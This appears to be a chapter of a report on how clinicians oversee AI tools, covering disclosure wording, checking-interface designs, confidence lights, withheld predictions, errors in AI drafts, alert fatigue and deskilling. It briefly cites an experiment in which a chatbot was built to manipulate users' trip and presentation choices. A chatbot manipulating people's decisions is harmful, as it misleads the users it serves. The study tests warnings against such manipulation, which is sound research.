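Patients give a clinician's involvement a lot of weight. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) had 3,000 US adults choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. Having a clinician present raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. FDA approval raised it by 11.1 points, AI that performed as well as a general practitioner instead of worse raised it by 19.1, and AI that outperformed a specialist raised it by 32.5. Bracic and colleagues warn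 that clinicians have limited ability to oversee AI, so patients may be relying on a safeguard that is weaker than they think. However, the researchers didn't ask what people expected the clinician to do, or test the phrase "reviewed by a doctor".

The wording that patients like best could similarly mislead them. When Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 participants to rank five disclosures, 33% put "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" first, more than chose any other. A reader could easily think the doctor wrote the message and software corrected the spelling. California bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional oversees them when none does, as Razmazma, Ratican and colleagues explain in *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare*. But that ban doesn't apply if a clinician has reviewed the message, even hurriedly.

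Clinics therefore have an incentive to disclose little or to word the notice reassuringly. Not telling patients could help some of them, if a notice would lead them to refuse a drug they need. But the measured losses of trust are small, and Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, even if knowing makes them less satisfied. A patient who trusts a draft slightly less may also be more likely to question a mistake in it. Clinics could reduce the risk of false reassurance by saying what the doctor did, such as "Dr Lee compared this list with your hospital drug chart". They should include that sentence only when she has done it, not as part of a template.

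### Finding out which disclosures inform people

Satisfaction scores can't show which disclosure notice is best, because a vague one may score well by leaving out whatever would worry people. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on AI-assisted communication, calls for trials that measure patients' understanding, trust, adherence, safety and health.

A useful trial would randomly assign patients to receive no notice, a general statement that the clinic uses AI, or a specific account of what the AI did, what the clinician checked and how to reach a person. Researchers would then ask patients to explain these points in their own words and to estimate how many errors remain in 100 reviewed messages, and would compare the estimates with the clinic's measured rate. If patients expected one error and the clinic measured five, the notice would be too reassuring.

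The most important result would be whether patients challenged wrong statements more often without challenging many more right ones. Researchers could use summaries of completed visits, so that an error wouldn't change anyone's treatment. If 20% of patients with an error in their summary reported it after the general notice and 40% did after the specific one, the trial would need about 80 such patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. If 5% of summaries contained errors, that would mean about 1,600 patients per group. The trial should include enough older patients and enough people who need an interpreter to analyze each population separately, and record how long each patient who asked for a human decision waited for one.

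## Should checking be effortless or should the design slow clinicians down?

A clinic can truthfully write "Dr Lee compared this list with your hospital drug chart" only if Dr Lee makes the comparison, and the design of her screen affects whether she does. She can compare the two quickly if the software puts the agent's list beside the chart, but if it shows a finished draft above a large "accept" button, she can sign without opening the chart.

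Some designers want checking to take as little effort as possible. A clinician who has to open another window or answer the same question 40 times a day will start to ignore the tool or find a way around it. Others reply that clinicians accept drafts they haven't examined when accepting takes no effort, so the software should make them stop and think, even if that annoys them. Patients may prefer the second approach. The German participants in the experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues suggested that doctors are better protected against wrong advice if they form a judgement before seeing the AI's diagnosis.

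The two sides disagree partly because they count different kinds of effort. Getting advice, accepting it and rejecting it each take work, and a design can make one easier while making another harder. In the BMJ article's thyroid example, the doctor has to justify rejecting the AI's advice but not accepting it, so agreeing is easier. A hospital could correct that by asking for a one-line reason in both cases, or in neither.

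### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, nearly all in Nairobi. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model to look for mistakes in the officers' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool's design changed.

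The first version, introduced in February 2024, required clinicians to click a button during the visit and choose what they wanted feedback on. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that needs no request. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The clinician then sees one of three signals, on average within three seconds:

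- a green tick, if the model has no concerns;
- a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore;
- a red pop-up for a safety problem, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, but can then overrule.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. In an early version without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning appeared. Penda also made the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history to avoid alert fatigue.

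AI Consult is designed to make advice easy to get and serious warnings hard to miss. It comments on decisions the clinician has already written down, whereas many agents give the clinician a finished draft to check. Its results are therefore better evidence on how to deliver warnings than on how to help clinicians catch an agent's errors.

### What changed after the first month

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their breakdown by group adds up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits.

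| | First month | From 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors with AI Consult | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors with AI Consult | 4% (not significant) | 13% |
| Visits that ended with an unresolved red warning, clinicians with AI Consult | 35–40% | fell to 20% |
| Visits that ended with an unresolved red warning, clinicians who couldn't see the warnings | 35–40% | about 40% |

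From March, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians had training but little follow-up in the first month, and they often ignored red warnings because they didn't know how important these were. The software was also slow when many clinicians used it at once, and red warnings didn't always appear. During that month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warnings.

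Penda then worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached others individually and showed them how the tool had helped. Managers tracked how often each clinician left a red warning unresolved and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because a warning about a drug is of little use after the patient has collected the drug.

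The improvement can't all be attributed to the effortless interface, because Penda was also fixing the software and changing how it managed staff over the same few months, and the study can't separate these effects. Clinicians with AI Consult no longer had to ask for advice, but they still had to act on it, and their visits took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 minutes for the others. The gap was widest in visits where the tool ran most often.

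Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also rewards them for following wrong warnings as much as right ones. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything up. Penda reviewed its red warnings and found them generally good, but a hospital that copied the method should also check whether clinicians had good reason to reject warnings.

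OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, paid for the study and helped to analyse it. The physicians judged care from the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was. In another evaluation, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), reviewers rated AI-assisted plans more highly, but physicians on site saw little or no improvement in treatment decisions. Penda later began a randomised trial to test whether patients do better with AI Consult.

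### Making people think first

**Cognitive forcing** designs make users think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own judgement first. Doctors already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to question a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong.

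Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with immediate advice, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others, so these designs may do least for the clinicians who are most inclined to skim.

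Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate some of their choices. People with no protection followed its manipulative recommendations 72% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw a warning at the right moment. When people also had to write a response to the warning, there was no detectable benefit over having no warning. Writing may have drawn attention away from the chatbot's message, although the researchers didn't test that explanation. With only 30 people in each group, they could also have missed a small benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

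Clinics could still use forcing, but its drawbacks add up. A 30-second wait on each of 60 drafts would take half an hour of a doctor's day. Asking doctors for their own answer first suits a single diagnosis better than a discharge plan with 20 decisions, because a doctor who had to write the whole plan first would gain little from the agent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns people reviewing an AI's plan for a writing task, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

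Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, propose a lighter check, in which a doctor who uses a model's estimate of a patient's chance of surviving a year might answer a few brief questions or complete a checklist. They call for research on such designs but don't test one. On a discharge plan, the software could show a single question, such as "Which medicines did the ward stop?", and the doctor would have to open the drug chart to answer it.

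### When the effort seems worthwhile

How much effort people will accept also depends on whether they think it achieves anything. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors who checked an AI learning assistant. The tutors generally found the workload manageable, but one complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

After two months, the researchers changed the interface. Tutors could now filter conversations and choose which ones to review, save some for later, share interesting cases with each other, receive comments on their feedback and send messages to students. The filter made the work more varied, and tutors valued the contact with colleagues. But they were still unsure whether their corrections had any effect. Some started messaging students to make their corrections more direct. One misused the feature to send feedback about the AI's individual replies,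 because the official form covered only whole conversations.

This small study of tutors can't predict how doctors would behave, but it suggests that a hospital should tell clinicians what happened after they corrected an agent. A doctor who learned that her report had stopped the agent from restarting old medicines would have a reason to check the next medicine list.

### A traffic light for the AI's advice

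In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a cue that draws physicians' attention to doubtful advice without requiring a response. Their trial in Lahore included 72 physicians who had been trained to use language models. The set-up resembled the earlier trial there, with six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, but every physician's advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

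According to the plan that Qazi and colleagues registered for the trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green only if all three models are completely confident. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was therefore rating advice from its own model.

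Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The gain is about half the size of the drop in the earlier Lahore trial, where flawed advice from an older version of ChatGPT lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. This is promising for cues that add almost no work. But the score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from using right advice better. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the general accuracy figure.

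### When the light is wrong

Suppose a hospital used such a light for the agent that recommended stopping apixaban, but gave the three rating models only the agent's summary. The summary said that the woman had had a brain bleed, so all three models might agree that she should stop the drug, and the light would turn green. Dr Lee would then seem to have three more opinions in favour, although none of the models had read the letter about the sister. Models can also make the same mistake because they learned from the same outdated guideline.

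The physicians who rated the records found treatment errors in 34% of visits in which AI Consult's last signal about treatment was green, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. The colours were useful, but a clinician who took green to mean "safe" would have missed many errors. Some of those errors are open to dispute, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one.

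In the earlier invented example, 50 of an agent's 1,000 drafts were wrong and reviewers caught 40% of the errors. Suppose that with a light, reviewers caught 70% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because they tended to skim drafts marked green.

| Share of errors that the light marks red | Errors caught under red | Errors caught under green | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
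| No light | – | – | 30 |
| 80% | 28 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 20 |
| 60% | 21 of 30 | 4 of 20 | 25 |
| 40% | 14 of 20 | 6 of 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 35 |

With these numbers, the light helps only if it marks more than 40% of the errors red. Even with the best light in the table, clinicians find two of the ten errors marked green, but they would have found about four without the light.

False red lights can lead a doctor to reject good advice or to stop taking red seriously. The Lahore rule sets strict conditions for green, which limits false reassurance. However, if most drafts were orange as a result, the colour would do little to help the doctor decide which ones to read closely. A hospital could measure false greens and false reds before launch by running the light without showing it to doctors, as Penda did for half of its clinicians, and asking experts to check a sample of drafts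 of each colour.

### Withholding advice that might mislead

Software could withhold doubtful advice, as *Just how sure are you?* proposes, instead of marking it red. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach, known as **selective prediction**, on 259 clinicians in nine US states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, as in the team's heatmap experiment, and decided whether each patient needed antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) or steroids.

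Every clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. In three of those six cases, the researchers had classed at least one of the AI's predictions as potentially harmful. About half the clinicians saw all the predictions. For the others, the software replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message that the model "defers to you" and still showed the rest. The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

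| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still left out as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. They had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction didn't indicate whether the patient had the disease, yet some may have read it as a sign that the patient didn't. The conditions the AI did mention may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before were barely affected, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

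A hospital would probably get worse results from the same method. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. Software in a hospital wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong and would sometimes show a harmful one.

An agent could create the same problem by leaving a treatment it was unsure about out of a draft. The doctor would see a list that looked complete and might not think of antibiotics. It would probably be safer to include the line "Antibiotics: not assessed" and require the doctor to choose yes or no before signing. This would be a form of cognitive forcing used only where the agent was unsure, but it would still need testing.

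### An agent that stops when the clinician isn't engaged

*Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration* (Kadem and Al-Khazraji, 2025) proposes that an agent should disengage when it detects that the clinician isn't engaged enough to supervise it. The paper also suggests AI that adapts to physical signs of mental load, and simulated clinics where researchers could study such designs without putting patients at risk. There is no evidence yet that the disengagement check prevents errors.

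The main difficulty is measuring how carefully clinicians check. Time spent on a draft is an unreliable measure, because an experienced doctor may check a simple renewal properly in five seconds, while a distracted one may leave a draft open during a ten-minute phone call. Eye tracking could show that a doctor looked at a kidney test result, but not that she noticed its date, and many clinicians would object to software that watched them all day. A more direct method would be to occasionally include a draft with a known mistake and record whether the doctor catches it. The hospital would intercept the draft before it could take effect.

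Stopping the renewal queue can also harm patients. If the agent stopped it because a tired doctor was signing too quickly, the woman who takes lisinopril might run out of tablets. The agent would need to pass her case to another clinician, which it can't do in a clinic with only one.

Penda's data suggest a slower and less intrusive alternative to having software judge clinicians' attention minute by minute. The clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues think they may have been generally disengaged. A manager who saw that pattern over several weeks could talk to the clinician or shorten the queue.

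### Matching the effort to the decision

Clinicians have limited attention, so a hospital should ask for more of it where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, or where the agent is probably wrong. The table below is an inference from the evidence in this section, and no study has tested its combinations.

| Can staff reverse it in time? | Possible harm | Uncertainty | What the design asks of the clinician | Example |
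|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Minor | Low | Nothing beyond normal work; auditors check a sample later | Layout of a visit note |
| Yes | Minor | High | A glance at a highlighted passage | An abbreviation with two meanings |
| Yes, if someone notices soon | Serious | Low | A signature beside the facts that matter most | Lisinopril renewal with a recent normal kidney test |
| Yes, if someone notices soon | Serious | High | An answer to a specific question before signing | Lisinopril renewal for a patient who takes ibuprofen |
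| Often no | Severe | Low | Opening the source before signing, even if the light is green | Stopping apixaban after a bleed that the record appears to confirm |
| Often no | Severe | High | A decision of the clinician's own before the agent's advice appears, and a second clinician if they disagree | Stopping apixaban when the records conflict |

A severe, irreversible action always requires a check, even when the estimated uncertainty is low, because the estimate may be wrong. The extra time is manageable if such actions are rare. If 5% of 1,000 drafts each required an extra minute, clinicians would spend 50 minutes on these checks, compared with almost 17 hours if every draft did.

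A cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole wards or clinics to different designs, could test this approach. All groups would use the same agent, but one would have low-effort checking for every draft, another would have cognitive forcing for every draft, and a third would follow the table. The trial should last at least three months to give clinicians time to get used to the prompts and find ways around them. Researchers would record how often clinicians accepted wrong drafts, rejected right ones or bypassed a step, and how long they took. The researchers would also add some drafts with known errors and a misleading green light, and have a pharmacist stop any that a clinician signed.

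If low-effort checking caught 40% of errors and the matched design caught 60%, researchers would need about 100 wrong drafts in each group to detect the difference reliably. If 2% of drafts were wrong, each group would need about 5,000 drafts, and more in practice because clinicians on the same ward tend to behave alike. Researchers should count severe errors separately, because hospitals would have little reason to impose the extra steps if the matched design caught no more of those than low-effort checking did.

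## How do workload, alerts and lost practice weaken oversight?

Even if nobody decides to stop checking, a checking screen that works well in a three-month trial can fail in its second year, once the agent handles more work and the doctors have got used to it.

### From careful review to routine signature

Suppose a clinic introduces an agent that drafts letters and prescription renewals. At first, each doctor gets ten drafts a day and spends three minutes checking each one, so the clinic sets aside half an hour. The agent does well, and the clinic gives it more kinds of work. Six months later, each doctor gets 30 drafts a day. At three minutes each, checking them would take 90 minutes, but the schedule still allows 30, and nobody has planned where the other hour will come from. A doctor can stay late, see fewer patients or read faster.

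Reading faster seems reasonable because almost every draft is right. If 2% of drafts contain an error, even a perfect reviewer would find only three errors in a week of 150 drafts. It is hard to keep looking for something so rare, and after a year the doctor spends about 20 seconds on each draft. The table illustrates 100 working days at each stage, assuming a constant error rate for the agent and using invented catch rates.

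| | At the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts per day | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Time spent on each | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| Review time per day | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Drafts with an error | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 42 | 54 |

This could look like progress in the clinic's log, because the share of drafts the doctor corrects falls from 1.2% to 0.2%. Time is the only one of the four conditions for effective oversight that she has lost.

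Three minutes may be too short for some documents. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted visit note. At that pace, 30 notes would take two and a quarter hours.

### Patient messages sent with errors

Many primary care doctors already review AI drafts when answering patients' online messages. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it.

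Twenty physicians sent 35–45% of the flawed AI-drafted patient messages unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), and 13 to 15 of them failed to correct the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply that contained an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the AI drafts safe and 80% agreed that using them reduced their cognitive workload, so a hospital that surveyed only its doctors' opinions of the tool would have received mostly favorable answers.

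These physicians handled only 18 messages, so the experiment can't show whether attention fades over months of use. It suggests that many errors would get through even before attention faded.

In clinical practice, clinicians have left most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, so staff had more text to look at. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened.

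Drafts can also create work when they miss what the doctor knows about the patient. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers compared AI replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

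### How MedAgentBrief writes a discharge summary

A discharge summary takes more work to check than a message, because the facts may be spread over a dozen notes. Stanford's MedAgentBrief tries to make that easier with source links. Stanford calls the system an agent, although it follows a fixed sequence of steps. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe the sequence:

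1. A language model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note.
2. It then works through the remaining progress notes in date order. From each one it adds important information to the draft, and it tags each new statement with the note it came from.
3. In a final pass, the model looks for claims that the notes don't support and tries to correct them. The software then turns the tags into links to the full notes.

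The *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* has a "Show Citations" switch, so a reader can display the links when needed.

Grolleau and colleagues tested the MedAgentBrief sequence on the records of 30 past patients. For each patient, physicians had named three facts that a good summary must include. GPT-4o included 48% of those facts when it wrote a summary from all the notes in a single step, and 65% when it followed the sequence.

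The links and the final pass are better suited to finding invented statements than missing ones. A doctor can click on a sentence to see whether a note supports it, but omitted information has no link to click. A link can also make a misleading sentence look sound. One summary in the tests described a patient's switch between two blood thinners, from fondaparinux to apixaban, as if the patient were starting treatment for the first time. A link to the note recording the apixaban prescription would seem to confirm this unless the doctor also read the earlier notes.

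### Ten weeks on a hospital ward

Stanford tried an AI system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro that drafts discharge summaries with 11 hospital physicians on a 24-bed unit from 1 August to 11 October 2025. Every morning, the physicians received an email with a draft for each of their patients, which they could ignore (Stanford, *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, 2026). The system wrote a new draft every night, so it produced 1,274 summaries for 384 discharges. The physicians used AI text in 219 of the final summaries, or 57%.

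They also gave feedback on 100 unedited summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented statements in 2%. This pattern fits a design that guards mainly against invention. The omissions included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis, according to TechTarget. Omissions also stood out in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, which compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who didn't know who had written each summary rated the AI's as less complete than the physicians' but about equally correct.

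The Stanford physicians judged that 88 of the 100 summaries had no potential for harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. That summary included a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted the fact that the patient had already finished the nine-day treatment. The oral drug was meant to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

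The feedback probably makes the system look slightly better than it is. Physicians commented on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so they may have discarded some of the worst without saying why.

### Why the work felt faster than it was

Physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, and nearly a third thought they were saving more than 15. The hospital's logs showed that the time per summary fell by 2.9 minutes at best, from 10.7 to 7.8, and this difference could be due to chance. Of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five became faster and two became slower.

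The Stanford researchers think revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. The logs may also have missed some time savings because they recorded only time spent in the discharge summary. A physician who used the draft instead of reading a week of notes could have saved time elsewhere.

Reducing effort matters to doctors even when it saves little time. In one pilot, average exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but exhaustion rose for two of the ten physicians who answered both surveys, and cognitive load rose for three. The pilot had no comparison group, so other changes on the ward might have contributed to the average improvement. *Passive AI Detection of Stress and Burnout Among Frontline Workers* cites a larger pilot by Garcia and colleagues, in which 162 clinicians reported less cognitive burden and exhaustion after five weeks with AI-drafted message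 replies, but saved no significant time.

Oversight could suffer if hospitals mistake a reduction in doctors' effort for a saving in time. Suppose a doctor discharges six patients a day and the hospital believes that each summary now takes ten minutes less. The hospital might fill that hour with more patients, although the doctor has gained at most 17 minutes. The doctor would then have to take at least 43 minutes from other work, and checking drafts is one of the easiest things to cut. The MedAgentBrief researchers warn that pressure to see more patients could cancel the benefit, according to epocrates.

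Some of the effort saved may also have been useful, because a doctor who writes a summary has to reconstruct the patient's stay and may notice what a ready-made draft leaves out. But a draft can also help a doctor notice something they had missed. April Liang, a Stanford physician and co-author of the study, said she hadn't been fully aware of a patient's anaemia until she read one of the summaries.

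Stanford kept the tool running for six months after the pilot, then turned it off in April 2026 because its health record supplier was about to introduce a similar one. The ten weeks of data can't show whether physicians kept reading drafts as carefully as they did at first.

### Too many warnings

Hospitals often add warnings to make up for hurried reading, but warnings need attention too. Clinicians who receive too many warnings, or too many unhelpful ones, start to pay less attention to them. This is called alert fatigue, and it predates AI agents. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of drug safety alerts. More recently, clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya ended 35–40% of visits with an unresolved red warning during the AI tool's first month.

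A high override rate isn't always a sign of fatigue, because many alerts should be overridden. About 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, so a doctor who overrode 88 out of 100 might be making no mistakes, while one who overrode 95 would be dismissing at least seven real warnings. As with an agent's drafts, a hospital can distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones only by checking which alerts were right.

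Agents can add new interruptions, such as a case passed to a human or a coloured light beside a draft. An unwanted draft is much like a false alarm, because somebody has to look at it before rejecting it. Even a helpful signal can become tiring. In a Norwegian study of AI that marks possible growths in the bowel, some endoscopists found the system's sound disturbing, although they minded the box on the screen less.

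### Supervision that never ends

Someone responsible for an agent that keeps acting may never finish overseeing it, whereas a doctor reviewing a queue of drafts is done for the day after signing the last one. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about such agents between November 2025 and February 2026.

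The participants hoped that agents would take over paperwork and coordination and leave them more time for patients. But they expected to spend time monitoring the agents, correcting mistakes and dealing with unusual cases. Mache and colleagues call this "second-order workload", meaning work that comes from supervising a task instead of doing it. Several participants worried about having to follow several automated processes at once. One nurse expected never to feel fully "done", because the system would keep running after her own work had finished. She also feared that people would stop questioning a system that usually works.

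Most of these comments are predictions. The interviewers first gave everyone a standard description of agentic AI, and the participants had volunteered, so the interviews can't show how much extra work agents create. They do reveal a problem that a study of drafts would miss. If an agent acts overnight, the hospital has to decide who watches it after the day shift goes home. Staff could hand over responsibility for the agent at each change of shift, as they already do for patients. Participants also wanted clear limits on what an agent may do alone, and training in recognising its mistakes.

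### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

Even a doctor with plenty of time may become a worse reviewer from lack of practice. When clinicians lose their own ability by relying on a system, it is called deskilling. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share of these examinations in which the doctor found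 at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, later followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages in the table aren't directly comparable between countries.

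| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after adjustment there was no sign that they had learned to find more without it. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

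The two studies' findings could both be true, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is removed. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors kept using AI for some patients and their detection rate without it didn't decline. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

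Workload could also explain the Polish result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations that met the study's criteria rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 in a similar period afterwards. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below their rate before it arrived. AI usually raises detection in trials, so something besides lost skill may have changed, although the difference could be due to chance.

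Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if using AI makes doctors less careful when they work without it, trials comparing work with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit, because doctors in the comparison group would perform worse than they otherwise would.

Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning a result from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. That seems right, since the doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and a few months is a short time to lose a skill. Reduced attention would explain a fall in performance better than forgotten technique, and Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors became less focused and motivated. Neither study tested whether doctors who stop writing discharge summaries become worse at noticing what one leaves out.

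### What aviation learned

Airlines faced the same problem decades earlier. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft and didn't recover. All 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the crew had no training in manual handling at high altitude.

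Without practice, pilots may lose mental skills more than manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues reported in 2014 that 16 airline pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. Reviewing an agent's work is more like these mental tasks than like steering. A doctor may remember how to prescribe apixaban but lose the habit of asking where a diagnosis came from.

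In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Pilots also practise emergencies in simulators and have to pass regular tests there. Similarly, hospitals could have doctors write some discharge summaries themselves and review simulated drafts with known errors. Doctors have to practise noticing failures as well as taking over, because a wrong discharge summary looks like all the others, whereas an autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects.

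### Which countermeasures have been tested

Screen design can help, but it doesn't add time to clinicians' schedules. Other measures address workload and lost practice more directly, though the evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | Problem | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule review time and limit each clinician's drafts | Rising volume | Arithmetic supports it, but it needs a trial |
| Improve the drafts or produce fewer | Unwanted text | Better prompts in New York raised use from 12% to 20%; use doesn't show how many errors remained |
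| Coach clinicians and follow up ignored warnings | Alert fatigue | Unresolved red warnings at Penda fell to 20% of visits, but the software improved at the same time |
| Use other models to look for missing facts | Omissions | Tested on 60 summaries of past hospital stays |
| Add drafts with known errors and tell clinicians what they missed | Fading attention | Airport security staff train with fake weapon images; hospitals would need their own trials |
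| Work regularly without AI | Lost practice | Polish doctors did so on some days, and detection still fell |

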